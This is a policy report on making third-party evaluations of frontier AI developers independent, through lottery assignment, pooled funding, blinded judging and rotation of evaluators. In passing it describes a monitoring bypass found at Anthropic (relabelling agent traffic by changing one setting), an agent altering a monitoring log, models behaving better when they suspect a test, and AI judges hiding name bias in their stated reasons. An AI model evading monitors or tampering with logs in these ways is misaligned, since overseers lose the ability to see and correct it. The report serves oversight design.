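Italy has used a lottery on a large scale to choose the professional accountants who must review towns' budgets. Mayors controlled who got the job until December 2012, when a reform studied in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) began to take this power away. For each post, local offices of the Interior Ministry now draw three names by computer from a list of accountants who have asked to be on it. The town has to appoint the first person drawn who is eligible and willing. It can reject someone who recently sat on its council, works as a local official or already audits eight towns.

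The reform reached each town when its existing auditor's three-year term ran out, so Vannutelli could compare towns that already had a randomly drawn auditor with similar towns still waiting for one. The drawn auditors immediately led towns to spend 9% more on repaying debt. Towns' net budget surplus also rose by 8%, mostly because they collected more property tax from people who had been avoiding it.

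The Gujarat experiment did not isolate the effect of random assignment. The Italian reform left auditors' duties and pay rules unchanged, which suggests that random assignment can help without new fees or back-checks. But Italy also set new experience requirements and effectively ended reappointment, and Vannutelli measured the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the auditors' reports.

The draw broke many personal ties. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, both figures were 1% or lower. The financial gains came mainly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. A lottery could not separate frontier AI evaluators from developers to the same degree, because so many evaluators belong to the same social circle as the developers' staff.

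### Why the lottery needs a filter

Italy required accountants to have more experience to audit larger towns. They needed two years' experience for a town of fewer than 5,000 people, and ten years' experience and at least two earlier appointments as a municipal auditor for a town of 15,000 or more.

A lottery without such a filter can be worse than letting the developer choose. Suppose that four out of 20 organisations know how to test an AI agent, and that a skilled organisation finds a certain serious flaw 80% of the time and an unskilled one 10% of the time. An evaluator drawn at random from all 20 would find the flaw 24% of the time. If the developer instead picked a skilled but timid evaluator that reported the flaw half the time, the public would be about twice as likely to hear of it.

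The Italian evidence suggests that a lottery limited to qualified candidates can keep most of the benefit. In larger towns, where only experienced municipal auditors could enter the draw, finances still improved. In the smallest towns, the gains came largely from newcomers to municipal auditing, who had as much general accounting experience as the established auditors. Vannutelli reports in a newer summary that the gains were larger where auditors had more expertise, so a lottery that gives up skill for independence could do worse overall.

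The filter also gives power to whoever writes it, so the administrator should publish its criteria before it knows which developer comes next.

Whoever runs the draw also has power. In Sicily, city councils run it themselves, which Vannutelli says creates a higher risk of illicit acts. Friuli Venezia Giulia, another region with its own rules, lets towns choose among the names drawn. In 2019, large towns elsewhere in Italy persuaded the national government to let them appoint the heads of their audit boards again. Developers would have at least as much reason to lobby for exceptions.

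### When turns or bids work better

Having evaluators take turns spreads the work evenly and needs no special software, but everyone can see who is next. A developer that controls its release dates could wait for a lenient evaluator's turn or befriend the next one in line. The administrator could keep the order secret, although in a small field people would soon work it out.

Bidding suits tasks that only a few organisations can do, or that evaluators might approach in very different ways. The European Union's AI Office has called for bids for help with the systemic risks of general-purpose AI (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). Bidding shows the administrator how each evaluator would do the work and what it would cost. But it favours organisations that are good at writing bids, and a small evaluator may not be able to spend weeks on a plan that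 will probably lose.

For routine assessments, the administrator could ask evaluators for short plans, have a panel reject the inadequate ones, and choose among the rest by lottery. The panel could then keep out a bad evaluator, but it couldn't guarantee the job to a friend unless it rejected everyone else.

### Assigning two evaluators

Two evaluators cost about twice as much as one, so the administrator should use two only when a mistake would have very serious consequences or the evidence leaves a lot of room for judgement. If each evaluator has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous flaw and they work independently, at least one will find it 84% of the time. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a flaw, the chance of at least one false alarm also rises, to 19%. The administrator needs to decide in advance what happens when the evaluators disagree. The obvious answer is to publish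 both conclusions and explain why they differ, which the AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to allow.

The gain depends on the evaluators not sharing blind spots. They should write up their findings before they compare notes, and the second draw should leave out organisations with close ties to the first evaluator. As an example of such a tie, Bak-Coleman points to Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Someone who wanted two independent opinions might prefer to pair one of these organisations with an evaluator outside their network, though the tie doesn't make either organisation's work unreliable.

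### Ten evaluators and four developers

In this invented example, an administrator has to assign evaluators from a pool of ten to four developers, W, X, Y and Z, to test how well each company monitors its own AI agents. The pool seems large enough to assign them by lottery.

| Evaluator | What the administrator knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Consults for W |
| 2 | Gets 30% of its income from donors with large holdings in W |
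| 3 | Research partner of X; busy until March |
| 4 | X owns a fifth of it |
| 5 | Its only team leader is married to a director of Y; busy until March |
| 6 | Sells compliance advice to W and Y |
| 7 | No conflicts |
| 8 | Tests only biological risks |
| 9 | Tests only how well models persuade people |
| 10 | New, and failed the practical examination |

The administrator first removes evaluators 8, 9 and 10 for every developer because they fail the skill filter. It then removes those with a tie to the developer. Next, it removes evaluators 2 and 4 for every developer because they have large financial stakes in a rival. Finally, it checks who is free to start.

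| Evaluators left after each filter | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Skill | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ties to the developer | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Stakes in a rival | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Free to start now | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Who they are | 7 | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 7 | 1, 6, 7 |

W has only one candidate left, evaluator 7, so it needs no lottery. The other three developers have more candidates, but their lists overlap. If all the assessments have to start now and each evaluator can do one at a time, evaluator 7 must go to W. That leaves only evaluator 1 for Y, and evaluator 6 for either X or Z. A draw can then decide only whether X or Z has to wait. If the administrator had drawn for X first, it might have assigned evaluator 7 to X and left W with nobody. It should start with the developer that has the fewest candidates, or draw at random from all the workable combinations.

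Waiting until March would help a great deal, because evaluators 3 and 5 would be free again and there would be 36 ways to give each developer a different evaluator. The administrator could also ask evaluator 7 to lead the assessment of W and borrow specialists from an organisation with a conflict of interest for narrow technical tasks. The administrator should try both options before relaxing the conflict rules.

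A draw between two candidates is fragile, because one refusal or successful objection leaves only one candidate. In Italy, about 20% of the auditors drawn first turned the job down, mostly because the town was far away. Fewer than 3% of towns needed a new draw, but Italy has more than 150,000 accountants who are allowed to do audits. An AI lottery needs at least three candidates to assign one evaluator, or four to assign two, if the choice is still to be random after one withdrawal. By that standard, W and Y would each have just enough candidates in March to draw one evaluator, but not two.

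The real pool could shrink faster than this one, because a strict rule about effective altruist donors might remove several of the Forum's members at once.

A lottery with only one eligible evaluator is still better than letting the developer choose. Developer W can predict that it will get evaluator 7, but it can't replace evaluator 7 with someone milder. The danger is that W will try to get evaluator 7 disqualified, for instance by offering its lead investigator a job.

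### Separating payment from choice

A developer can pay for an evaluation without buying influence if it doesn't decide who gets the money, how much they get or whether the money arrives. Even if an administrator picks the evaluator, a developer that pays the bill directly can delay payment, dispute the hours or refuse to cover extra work. The administrator can prevent this by collecting a set fee in advance.

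Kalkar and colleagues have worked out the most detailed version for AI. One body would decide which evaluators qualify and review the quality of their work. Under it, a fund administrator would collect the money and select, assign and pay evaluators. The administrator would have its own governance, which would exclude developers and evaluators.

The law would make developers pay. Fees would depend on the expected workload, such as how many model families a company has and how much they have changed, with a sliding scale for companies of different sizes. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the budget. The money would go into five accounts:

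- evaluations themselves;
- a protected reserve for repeat tests, incidents and disputed findings, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block;
- grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators;
- public reports on findings across the industry;
- the running costs of the system.

An allocation committee would oversee assignments. Its members would serve fixed terms, disclose their conflicts and stay out of decisions that affected them. Companies could advise on a task's technical requirements but would have no vote. Evaluators would bid by submitting an evaluation plan, and the committee would first judge each bid on technical quality, security, expertise and staffing. It would compare prices only among the bids that passed, so a cheap evaluator couldn't win with a bad plan. The committee would also consider earlier quality reviews.

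The evaluator would receive one payment after it finished collecting data, another after it delivered a package of evidence that others could inspect, and a third after it submitted its final assessment. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. To be paid, it would have to use certified staff and follow its approved plan or justify any changes to it.

Tying payment to a plan has a drawback, because the most useful evidence is sometimes unexpected. For example, METR's extra visits to OpenAI in the summer were not part of its original plan. The administrator would have to approve changes like that within days, and the protected reserve could pay for them. Kalkar and colleagues say that the committee should be "independently selected", but don't say who should select it. A developer that could influence appointments to the committee could indirectly influence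 which evaluators it is assigned.

Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They list industry levies, pools run by regulators and payment by insurers as alternatives to having developers pay evaluators, but recommend none because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

### Who could cut off the money

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a simpler, voluntary scheme. Each leading company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, or roughly $10 million on spending of $19 billion and $50 million on spending of $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money.

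If skilled staff cost $10,000 a week each, the 28 person-weeks that METR spent at Anthropic in the autumn would cost $280,000. With another $400,000 for computing, about what METR's summer investigation used, even the smaller contribution of $10 million would pay for nearly 15 such assessments, and a shortage of people would limit the field before a shortage of money did.

Koivula and Tlaie use the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund, which combines money from industry and donors, as their model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the Meridian Institute administered the fund independently. But the fund pays for research on models that companies have already deployed, so it doesn't show that they would let a shared fund send someone to examine an unreleased model.

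The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, with an opt-in fee from industry. It also predicts that partisan influence over federal agencies will grow after recent Supreme Court decisions. That influence could affect a federal clearinghouse too.

| Arrangement | What the money pays for | Who pays | Who could cut it off |
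|---|---|---|---|
| US audit regulator's support fee | Oversight of auditors | Listed companies and brokers, by law | Congress; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could shrink the budget |
| US drug user fees | Government review of new drugs | Drug companies, by law | Congress, by not renewing the fees |
| Health Effects Institute | Research on air pollution and health | The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers | Either funder, for its own share |
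| Meta's Oversight Board trust | A board that hears appeals about Meta's content decisions | Meta | Meta, by not adding more |
| AI Assessment Fund (proposed) | Choosing and paying AI evaluators | AI companies, voluntarily, and donors | Any company, for its own share |
| Federal clearinghouse (proposed) | Accrediting and assigning AI auditors | AI companies that opt in | Any company, by staying out; Congress |
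| Kalkar and colleagues' fund (proposed) | Choosing and paying AI evaluators | AI companies, by law | Legislators; the body that approves the budget could shrink it |

A compulsory fee can raise a lot of money. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the audit regulator, is funded this way and has approved a $350m budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). No single company can punish the regulator by refusing to pay, but politicians can still punish it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, before the Senate dropped the idea. The fee is also only a partial precedent for AI, because it funds the regulator, while listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

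Drug user fees have helped pay the Food and Drug Administration's reviewers since 1992. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the industry. Companies that can't choose their reviewer may still influence how long the review takes. If an AI fund also needed periodic renewal, developers could regularly bargain over the depth and speed of evaluations, so a permanent fee would be safer.

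The Health Effects Institute instead protects its research by having one committee oversee the studies and another review the results, both independent of the funders and of each other. It also helps that its two funders, carmakers and the government, have different interests, so neither can easily claim that the other controls the institute. But if one of them left, the institute would lose that balance as well as money.

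Meta put $130 million into its Oversight Board's trust to cover six years, and it can't take the money back. The trustees must also agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. These rules protect the board while the money lasts, but after that it needs more from Meta, so its members may become more careful about displeasing the company as the balance falls. An AI developer could give its evaluators the same guarantee, but it would have to contribute the money years before it was needed.

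A voluntary fund is most likely to lose contributors when its evaluators write harsh reports, which is also when it is most useful. If four developers contributed equally, one that left over a harsh report could take a quarter of the budget with it, and the others might then ask why they should pay for scrutiny that a competitor avoids. Multi-year contracts would reduce this risk, but only a law could require a company that never joined to contribute.

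### When a fixed fee rewards thin work

A fixed fee removes the reward for pleasing the developer, but it rewards the evaluator for doing less work. Suppose an evaluator receives $300,000 for an assessment and spends $25,000 on each week of work. It keeps $50,000 if it works carefully for ten weeks, and $150,000 if it rushes and finishes in six. If it were paid by the week instead, it would earn more by dragging the work out.

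Assigning evaluators by lottery can weaken their incentive to do careful work. When developers choose their evaluators, a reputation for either leniency or skill can bring in more work. A pure lottery removes both advantages, so careful evaluators get the same number of assignments as lazy ones. The administrator can restore the reward for skill by dropping evaluators that do poor work, or by giving good ones a better chance in the draw.

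The fee also has to cover the cost of the evaluation, as Gujarat's cut-price audits showed. Setting fees by workload band helps, as long as evaluators can request a higher fee when a system is harder to test than expected.

Paying in stages makes the crudest shortcuts harder, since an evaluator that must hand over its evidence can't easily invent it. But a thin set of tests may still look complete. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body review a sample of assessments and make evaluators redo unsupported work at their own expense. In the example above, redoing the four missing weeks would cost the evaluator $100,000, the same amount it saved by skipping them, so it could still expect to profit from skipping work unless reviewers caught it every time.

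Their proposal would also pause new assignments to an evaluator after serious or repeated failures. If a pause cost the evaluator a further $400,000, hurrying would stop being profitable once the chance of getting caught rose above 20%. In a pool as small as the one for W, however, the administrator might not be able to suspend anyone. Adding evaluators would then improve the work more than raising fees would, so there is good reason to spend some of the fund on training new ones.

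## Blinding evaluators

A lottery and a fixed fee reduce an evaluator's reasons to favour a developer, and blinding removes the information needed to do so. An expert who doesn't know whose model produced a transcript can't favour a friend's employer or a likely future client. Unlike disclosure rules, blinding also protects against biases that experts haven't noticed in themselves. Most of the evidence on how much difference blinding makes comes from medicine.

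### Blinded and unblinded assessors in the same trials

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues looked for trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, and found 21 with usable results, covering 4,391 patients (*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, 2012). Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how badly angina limited a patient's life.

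The odds of a bad outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides the odds for treated patients by the odds for the comparison group, so a figure below 1 means that the treatment seems to help. For each trial, the researchers calculated

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors

The average was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96, so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. Suppose blinded assessors find that 50% of untreated patients and 40% of treated patients fail to recover. Unblinded assessors who agreed about the untreated patients but exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% would report that only 30% of treated patients failed to recover.

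The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors did in the comparison groups, and 35% fewer in the treated groups.

The two sets of assessors still agreed about 78% of patients in a typical trial, and many of their disagreements cancelled out. Changing the unblinded verdict on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Two AI evaluators who agree about nearly every transcript could likewise reach different conclusions about a model if their few disagreements all go the same way.

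Unblinded assessors also exaggerate the benefit of a treatment when they score patients on a scale, such as one for the severity of an illness. The review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives the average exaggeration as 0.23 standard deviations. Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, so the unblinded assessors exaggerated it by about 68%. That percentage is very uncertain, with an interval from 14% to 230%.

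In more recent evidence from 43 trials with either kind of outcome, the odds ratio was exaggerated by an average of 29% (interval 8% to 45%). The average was 43% in industry-funded trials.

These averages include many assessors who probably didn't care much about the result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues expect the bias to be considerably larger among assessors with strong hopes or expectations, and they advise against using the average to correct any single trial. Frontier AI evaluators often have strong expectations because they know the developers' reputations and many of their staff.

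### Why other studies found no effect

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) used far more data and found no average effect. Within published meta-analyses, it compared trials that had blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that hadn't. For outcomes that required an observer's judgement, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 across 397 trials, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. The bias wasn't clearly larger for outcomes that required more judgement.

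Trials can differ in many ways besides blinding, however. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials without blinding may be closer to everyday medicine, with more varied patients who follow the treatment less strictly. The treatment would then help less in those trials, which could hide exaggeration by the unblinded assessors. Some assessors who were supposed to be blinded may have worked out who got which treatment. Reviewers may also be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when their results already agree.

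Comparing two assessments of the same patients avoids these problems but has others. Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and the ones that do may not be typical. The assessors may also have differed in more than blinding, as when one examined a patient's face in person and the other saw only a photograph. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review that covers both designs, rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between trials. That is a good reason to give more weight to Hróbjartsson's result than to Moustgaard's, even though Hróbjartsson's is based on fewer trials.

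The two results also conflict less than they seem to. Both intervals include a ratio of 0.9, so both studies are consistent with an average exaggeration of about 10%.

*Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found little bias in cancer trials where doctors knew who was taking the new drug. Compared with central reviewers who assessed the same patients again, the local doctors exaggerated the drugs' effect on how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse, but only by 5%. They did not exaggerate how often tumours shrank. Reviewers usually judge shrinkage by measuring scans according to a manual, which leaves less room for hope to influence the result.

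This small figure could be too low. Among trials in which both sets of reviewers judged whether cancer had got worse, only 62% published both results. For tumour shrinkage, 54% did. Funada and colleagues think sponsors are unlikely to publish results when the two sets of reviewers disagree. They sent 121 emails asking for missing details and received one reply with enough information. In 42 of the 114 trials they analysed, it was also unclear whether the central reviewers were blinded.

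In AI assessments too, blinding is likely to help most with questions that leave the most room for judgement, such as whether a model intended to deceive someone.

### What could be hidden in an AI assessment

At least six pieces of information could sway an AI evaluator. They are usually much harder to hide from the people who run the tests than from people who only read the results.

| Information | Hiding it from testers | Hiding it from judges who read transcripts | What is lost |
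|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's identity | Impossible inside the company; hard elsewhere | Partly feasible, with careful editing | Judges can't use their knowledge of the developer's systems |
| Model version | Feasible in some tests, if the versions have code names | Mostly feasible | Testers can't concentrate on what has changed |
| Who commissioned the work | Rarely feasible, since testers need an access agreement | Feasible, if an administrator hires the judges | Conflicts of interest are harder to manage |
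| Developer's own results | Feasible until testers record their own | Feasible | Testers may repeat work or miss a useful lead |
| Threshold that triggers restrictions | Rarely feasible if the developer's safety policy is public | Feasible, if judges score single transcripts | Testers can't focus on the range that matters |
| Other evaluators' conclusions | Feasible until testers submit their own, unless already public | Same | Evaluators can't build on each other's work |

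The developer's identity is the most important detail to hide from evaluators, and the hardest. A model may name its maker, or refuse a request in words that regular users recognise. An AI agent's transcript may also contain the names of the company's internal tools. An editor can remove these clues, but some of them may be evidence. If an agent altered a log used to monitor it, for example, blacking out the file's name could make a serious act look harmless. The editor should replace the name with a neutral description, such as "the monitoring log".

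The administrator can test whether the editing hid each transcript's developer by asking judges to guess it. If 60 transcripts are split equally among four developers, a judge who guesses at random should get about 15 right. The chance of getting 24 or more right this way is less than 1%, so a result that high would suggest that clues remain. The judge might still have rated the transcripts fairly, but the administrator could no longer rely on blinding to ensure it.

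Hiding the model version is useful when a developer says it has fixed a problem. An evaluator who expects the fix to work may read the new model's ambiguous answers more generously than the old one's. Judges who see unlabelled answers from both versions in random order can't do this unless they recognise the versions from their behaviour.

A known threshold can also distort judgement. Auditors in Gujarat reported many pollution readings just below the legal limit, and an AI evaluator might similarly hesitate over the one transcript that would push a model into a more restricted category. Judges who score transcripts one at a time, without seeing a running total, can't tell which score will decide the category. Someone else can add up the scores and compare the total with the threshold.

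Evaluators often have to see the developer's own results eventually, because checking them may be part of the job. An evaluator can record its own findings before reading the developer's, then note whether it changed its mind and why. This wouldn't work for Transluce's pilot, which is a review of OpenAI's own tests.

Hiding who commissioned the work makes conflict-of-interest rules harder to apply. Judges who don't know which developer a transcript comes from can't recuse themselves from assessing a former employer. The administrator therefore needs judges with no serious ties to any developer whose transcripts they might read. In the earlier example of 100 qualified people, only 40 would be eligible.

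### Separate teams for gathering and judging evidence

Embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices, so nobody can hide the developer from them. But the people who gather the evidence don't have to be the ones who judge it. An administrator could divide the work like this:

1. The embedded team runs its tests with full access and saves the transcripts. It adds a short factual note on anything a reader needs to know, such as what the agent had permission to do.
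2. The team passes on every transcript in which it can't rule out misbehaviour, along with a random sample of the others.
3. An editor who takes no part in judging replaces the identifying details. The embedded team checks that the meaning hasn't changed.
4. The administrator mixes the transcripts with some from other developers and with cases whose correct answer it already knows.
5. Each judge scores the transcripts alone, using written definitions, and submits the scores before learning whose models they were.
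6. The embedded team may then dispute a score in writing, and the final report includes both views.

Including several developers gives the judges the comparison group that AI evaluations usually lack, so one judge's strictness or leniency will matter less.

The embedded team can still bias the result through what it passes on. PLATO's adjudicators had a similar problem because they depended on files from hospitals, and some of those files may have revealed which drug a patient was taking. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, show what happens when central assessors see only the cases that local assessors consider suspicious. If the two make independent mistakes, the share of real events that they miss between them is

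local miss rate + central miss rate − (local miss rate × central miss rate)

Suppose an embedded team overlooks 20% of deceptive transcripts and the judges overlook 10% of those the team passes on. Together they would miss 28%, whereas judges who saw everything would miss 10%. Kahan and colleagues recommend sending central assessors every case except those that are definitely not events. An AI agent can produce too many transcripts for judges to read, but the random sample in step 2 would show roughly how many bad ones the team had dismissed.

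The cases with known answers measure the judges' mistakes. Some should contain misbehaviour that the administrator has confirmed, and others should look suspicious but be innocent. A judge who misses one bad transcript in five has an 11% chance of catching every bad transcript if ten are planted, but only about a 0.1% chance if 30 are. The planted cases have to look like the rest, or judges will recognise them and take more care. This means they need to be recent, because a transcript from a much older model may be easy to spot.

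Developers would have to show their transcripts to people who also judge their rivals. That may be hard to arrange voluntarily, especially for models that a company uses only internally. The editing also takes time, so this process suits a planned assessment better than an urgent investigation such as METR's at OpenAI in the summer.

Blinded judges can say how often a model deceived someone, but they can't say how dangerous that makes it without details of its safeguards, which could identify the company. Someone who knows those details has to write the overall conclusion, and that person could still favour the developer. Readers could at least compare the conclusion with the blinded scores.

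### Blinded grading in AI research

Researchers have already used blinded grading on AI models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models for problems such as social bias and flattery, using 60,112 scored evaluations. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, had also built most of the testing software, so Gringras included blinded scoring among the protections against favouring it.

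The same study shows that blinding can't fix a bad scoring method. Gringras found that detecting refusals with a simple rule instead of an AI judge would have changed four out of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them. Impartial judges can still apply a definition of deception that misses most of it.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes a study in which each participant put 62 questions to ten models and later rated the 620 answers without seeing which model had written them. Before rating, participants practised on five questions with example answers that already had ratings. But they had collected the answers themselves, so they might have remembered which model wrote some of them. Having different people collect and rate the answers would have avoided this.

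Each participant spent about 60 hours rating answers, or a little under six minutes per answer. At that speed, three judges each scoring the same 300 transcripts would need about 87 hours in total. An AI agent's transcript can be much longer than an answer to a question, so the total would probably be higher.

AI judges are cheaper, but they need blinding too. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents picked the best of several answers to each question. Some of the answers were mathematical proofs, and every answer was labeled with a model's name. The names substantially biased the agents' choices. In two published samples of the agents' comments on their work, neither agent mentioned the names, and one said it had picked the strongest proofs. An AI judge's account of its reasons is therefore poor evidence that it ignored whose model it was judging.

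An administrator could measure this bias. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models score the same answers with and without the name of the model that wrote them. Human judges might remember their earlier scores, so the administrator could instead show the names to a randomly chosen half of the panel. If the two halves gave nearly the same scores, the extra work of blinding would be hard to justify.

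Published reports should let readers judge the graders too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for reporting the number of human graders, their qualifications and affiliations, and how much they agreed with one another. Readers also need to know whether the graders could tell whose model they were judging.

### How many judges

Extra judges, like extra evaluators, reduce errors only if they make different mistakes. Kahan and colleagues give an example in which each assessor wrongly reports an event in 10% of the cases where none occurred. If three assessors make independent mistakes and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 2.8%.

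Kahan and colleagues also simulated a trial that would have had an 80% chance of detecting a real treatment effect if assessors made no mistakes. With one assessor who was wrong 20% of the time, the chance fell to about 40%. Using three such assessors raised it to 56% if their judgements were only slightly correlated, but made almost no difference if their judgements were very highly correlated. Going from five assessors to seven added less than four percentage points. They conclude that using more than three assessors generally adds little benefit.

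Three judges can cost less than three times as much as one if the third steps in only when the first two disagree, as in the POINT trial. If the first two are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of each other, they will disagree on about 18% of transcripts, so each transcript will need an average of 2.2 readings.

Kahan and colleagues were studying comparisons between two groups of patients, where honest errors make a real difference look smaller:

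measured difference = true difference × (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

If a fix reduced deception from 30% of transcripts to 10%, judges with false alarm and miss rates of 15% would report a fall of 14 percentage points instead of 20. If both rates were 5%, they would report a fall of 18 points.

AI evaluators often need to measure how common a behaviour is, and false alarms are a much bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model deceives its users in 1% of transcripts. A single judge with 10% error rates would flag about 11% of transcripts, and one in 12 of those would be deceptive. Three such judges, working independently and deciding by majority vote, would flag about 4%, and one in four of those would be deceptive. A new panel of three could recheck the flagged transcripts, which would remove nearly all the false alarms but raise the share of deceptive transcripts missed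 from about 3% to 5.5%. For rare behaviour, this would be a better use of money than having seven judges read every transcript.

When nobody knows whether local or central assessors are more accurate, Kahan and colleagues suggest using one local assessor and two central ones. The AI equivalent would be one embedded evaluator and two blinded judges. The embedded evaluator might recognize that a strange-looking command was routine at that company. But Kahan and colleagues assume all the assessors are blinded, and the embedded evaluator would not be. That person would cast the deciding vote whenever the two judges disagreed, when bias could do the most damage. It would be safer to let the embedded evaluator explain the command in the factual note and leave the voting to blinded judges.

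Judges can also discuss each case before voting. Discussion may help them catch mistakes, but one confident person may persuade everyone else, which would make three judges little better than one. The administrator could get some of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgment by having judges score every case independently, then discuss only the cases where they disagree.

Kahan and colleagues' results also assume that mistakes are equally likely in both groups, which blinding is meant to ensure. Three judges who know a transcript comes from a company they admire may agree with each other yet all be too lenient.

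### Hiding the test from the model or the developer

Blinding an evaluator is different from keeping a model unaware that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so evaluators try to make the test realistic, for example by using a company's actual tools and files. Blinding the judges doesn't prevent this problem, because the model has already acted by the time they read the transcript. An assessment may need blinded judges as well as a realistic test, because realism doesn't stop a judge from favouring the developer.

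The details that make a test realistic can also help judges identify the company. Editing the transcript after the test solves most of this problem. The editor should leave in any remark by the model that it may be in a test, because good behaviour is less reassuring when the model suspects it is being tested.

Evaluators may also want to hide the test questions from the developer, which might otherwise train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of a technical way to do this. The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions, some from the industry group MLCommons and others from Singapore's AI safety institute. The test ran inside a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt its memory so that even the company running it can't read the contents. Both sides checked a signed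 digital fingerprint of the enclave's software, then uploaded the model and the questions in encrypted form. The evaluators received only overall scores.

"Double-blind" has a different meaning here than in medicine. Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's inner workings, but everyone knew the model was Google's. The secrecy depends on sound software and on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding. In the pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, so the evaluators had to rely more heavily on the chip manufacturers.

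A similar enclave could help hide each model's identity from judges if it ran models from several developers and released their answers under code names. It would have to release the answers themselves, because judges can't assess deception from an overall score. Someone would still have to remove clues in the text that could identify the model.

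## Rotating evaluators

Rotation means replacing a developer's evaluator after a fixed time or number of assessments. Blinding can't protect evaluators who work inside the developer's offices, but rotation can at least limit how long they have to grow close to the company.

An evaluator that stays with one developer for a long time can learn its systems well enough to find less obvious flaws. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR found during its three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic's monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from its coding agent, Claude Code. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, which then bypassed the monitoring. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator that stays can also check whether the developer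 has fixed earlier problems, and whether the fixes still work after the systems change.

But evaluators who stay make friends at the developer, pick up its assumptions and come to count on being invited back. Short and colleagues found that factory auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the supplier before. Evaluators can also learn some useful things quickly, as METR's evaluator found the flaw at Anthropic within three weeks.

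### What to rotate

An appointing body can replace the individual evaluators, their whole organisation, or only the person who reviews the work and signs the report.

Replacing individual evaluators within the same organisation breaks up friendships with the developer's staff and gives the developer less reason to court any one person. The organisation keeps its records and its knowledge of the developer's systems, but it still has an interest in winning future work.

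Replacing the organisation reduces that interest. In the last year of a fixed term, the evaluator has no future fees to lose by being honest, so *F* in the earlier calculation falls to zero, and even a small chance that dishonesty will be discovered makes honesty the better choice. Earlier in the term, *F* can still be large if the developer can end the engagement. The evaluator might also soften its last report because it hopes to sell the developer consulting afterwards.

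Replacing only the reviewer is the easiest option, because a reviewer can read the evidence and question the team without working at the developer's offices. A new reviewer may notice that a conclusion is milder than the evidence warrants, but will probably miss a problem that the team never wrote down.

### Evidence from financial auditing

American law requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews it to step down after five years and stay off the audit for another five, but their firm can remain indefinitely.

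European Union law requires companies to rotate audit firms as well as partners. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) gives the limits as seven years for partners and ten for firms, though a company can keep its firm for longer if it puts the work out to tender or appoints a second firm to audit jointly. A firm that is replaced can't audit the company again for four years. The United States considered a similar rule but didn't adopt it because of concerns about cost. Large American accounting firms had estimated in 2003 that a new firm's first audit would cost over 20% more than its later ones. They stood to lose clients under the rule, so they had a reason to give a high figure.

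Researchers can rarely see what an auditor missed, so they rely on indirect signs of quality, such as how far a company's profits depend on unusual accounting adjustments and how investors respond to its reported earnings. Pettinicchio (2021) used measures like these in a setting where the law required rotation of both audit partners and audit firms. By these measures, audits improved when the partner changed. It found no further benefit from changing the firm, after separating out the effect of the new partner that a new firm brings.

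In China, audit partners corrected their clients' accounts more often in their last year before compulsory rotation, and their successors did so more often in their first year. The departing partners may have taken more care because they knew someone new would soon look at their work. The successors may have noticed more because they were new to the accounts.

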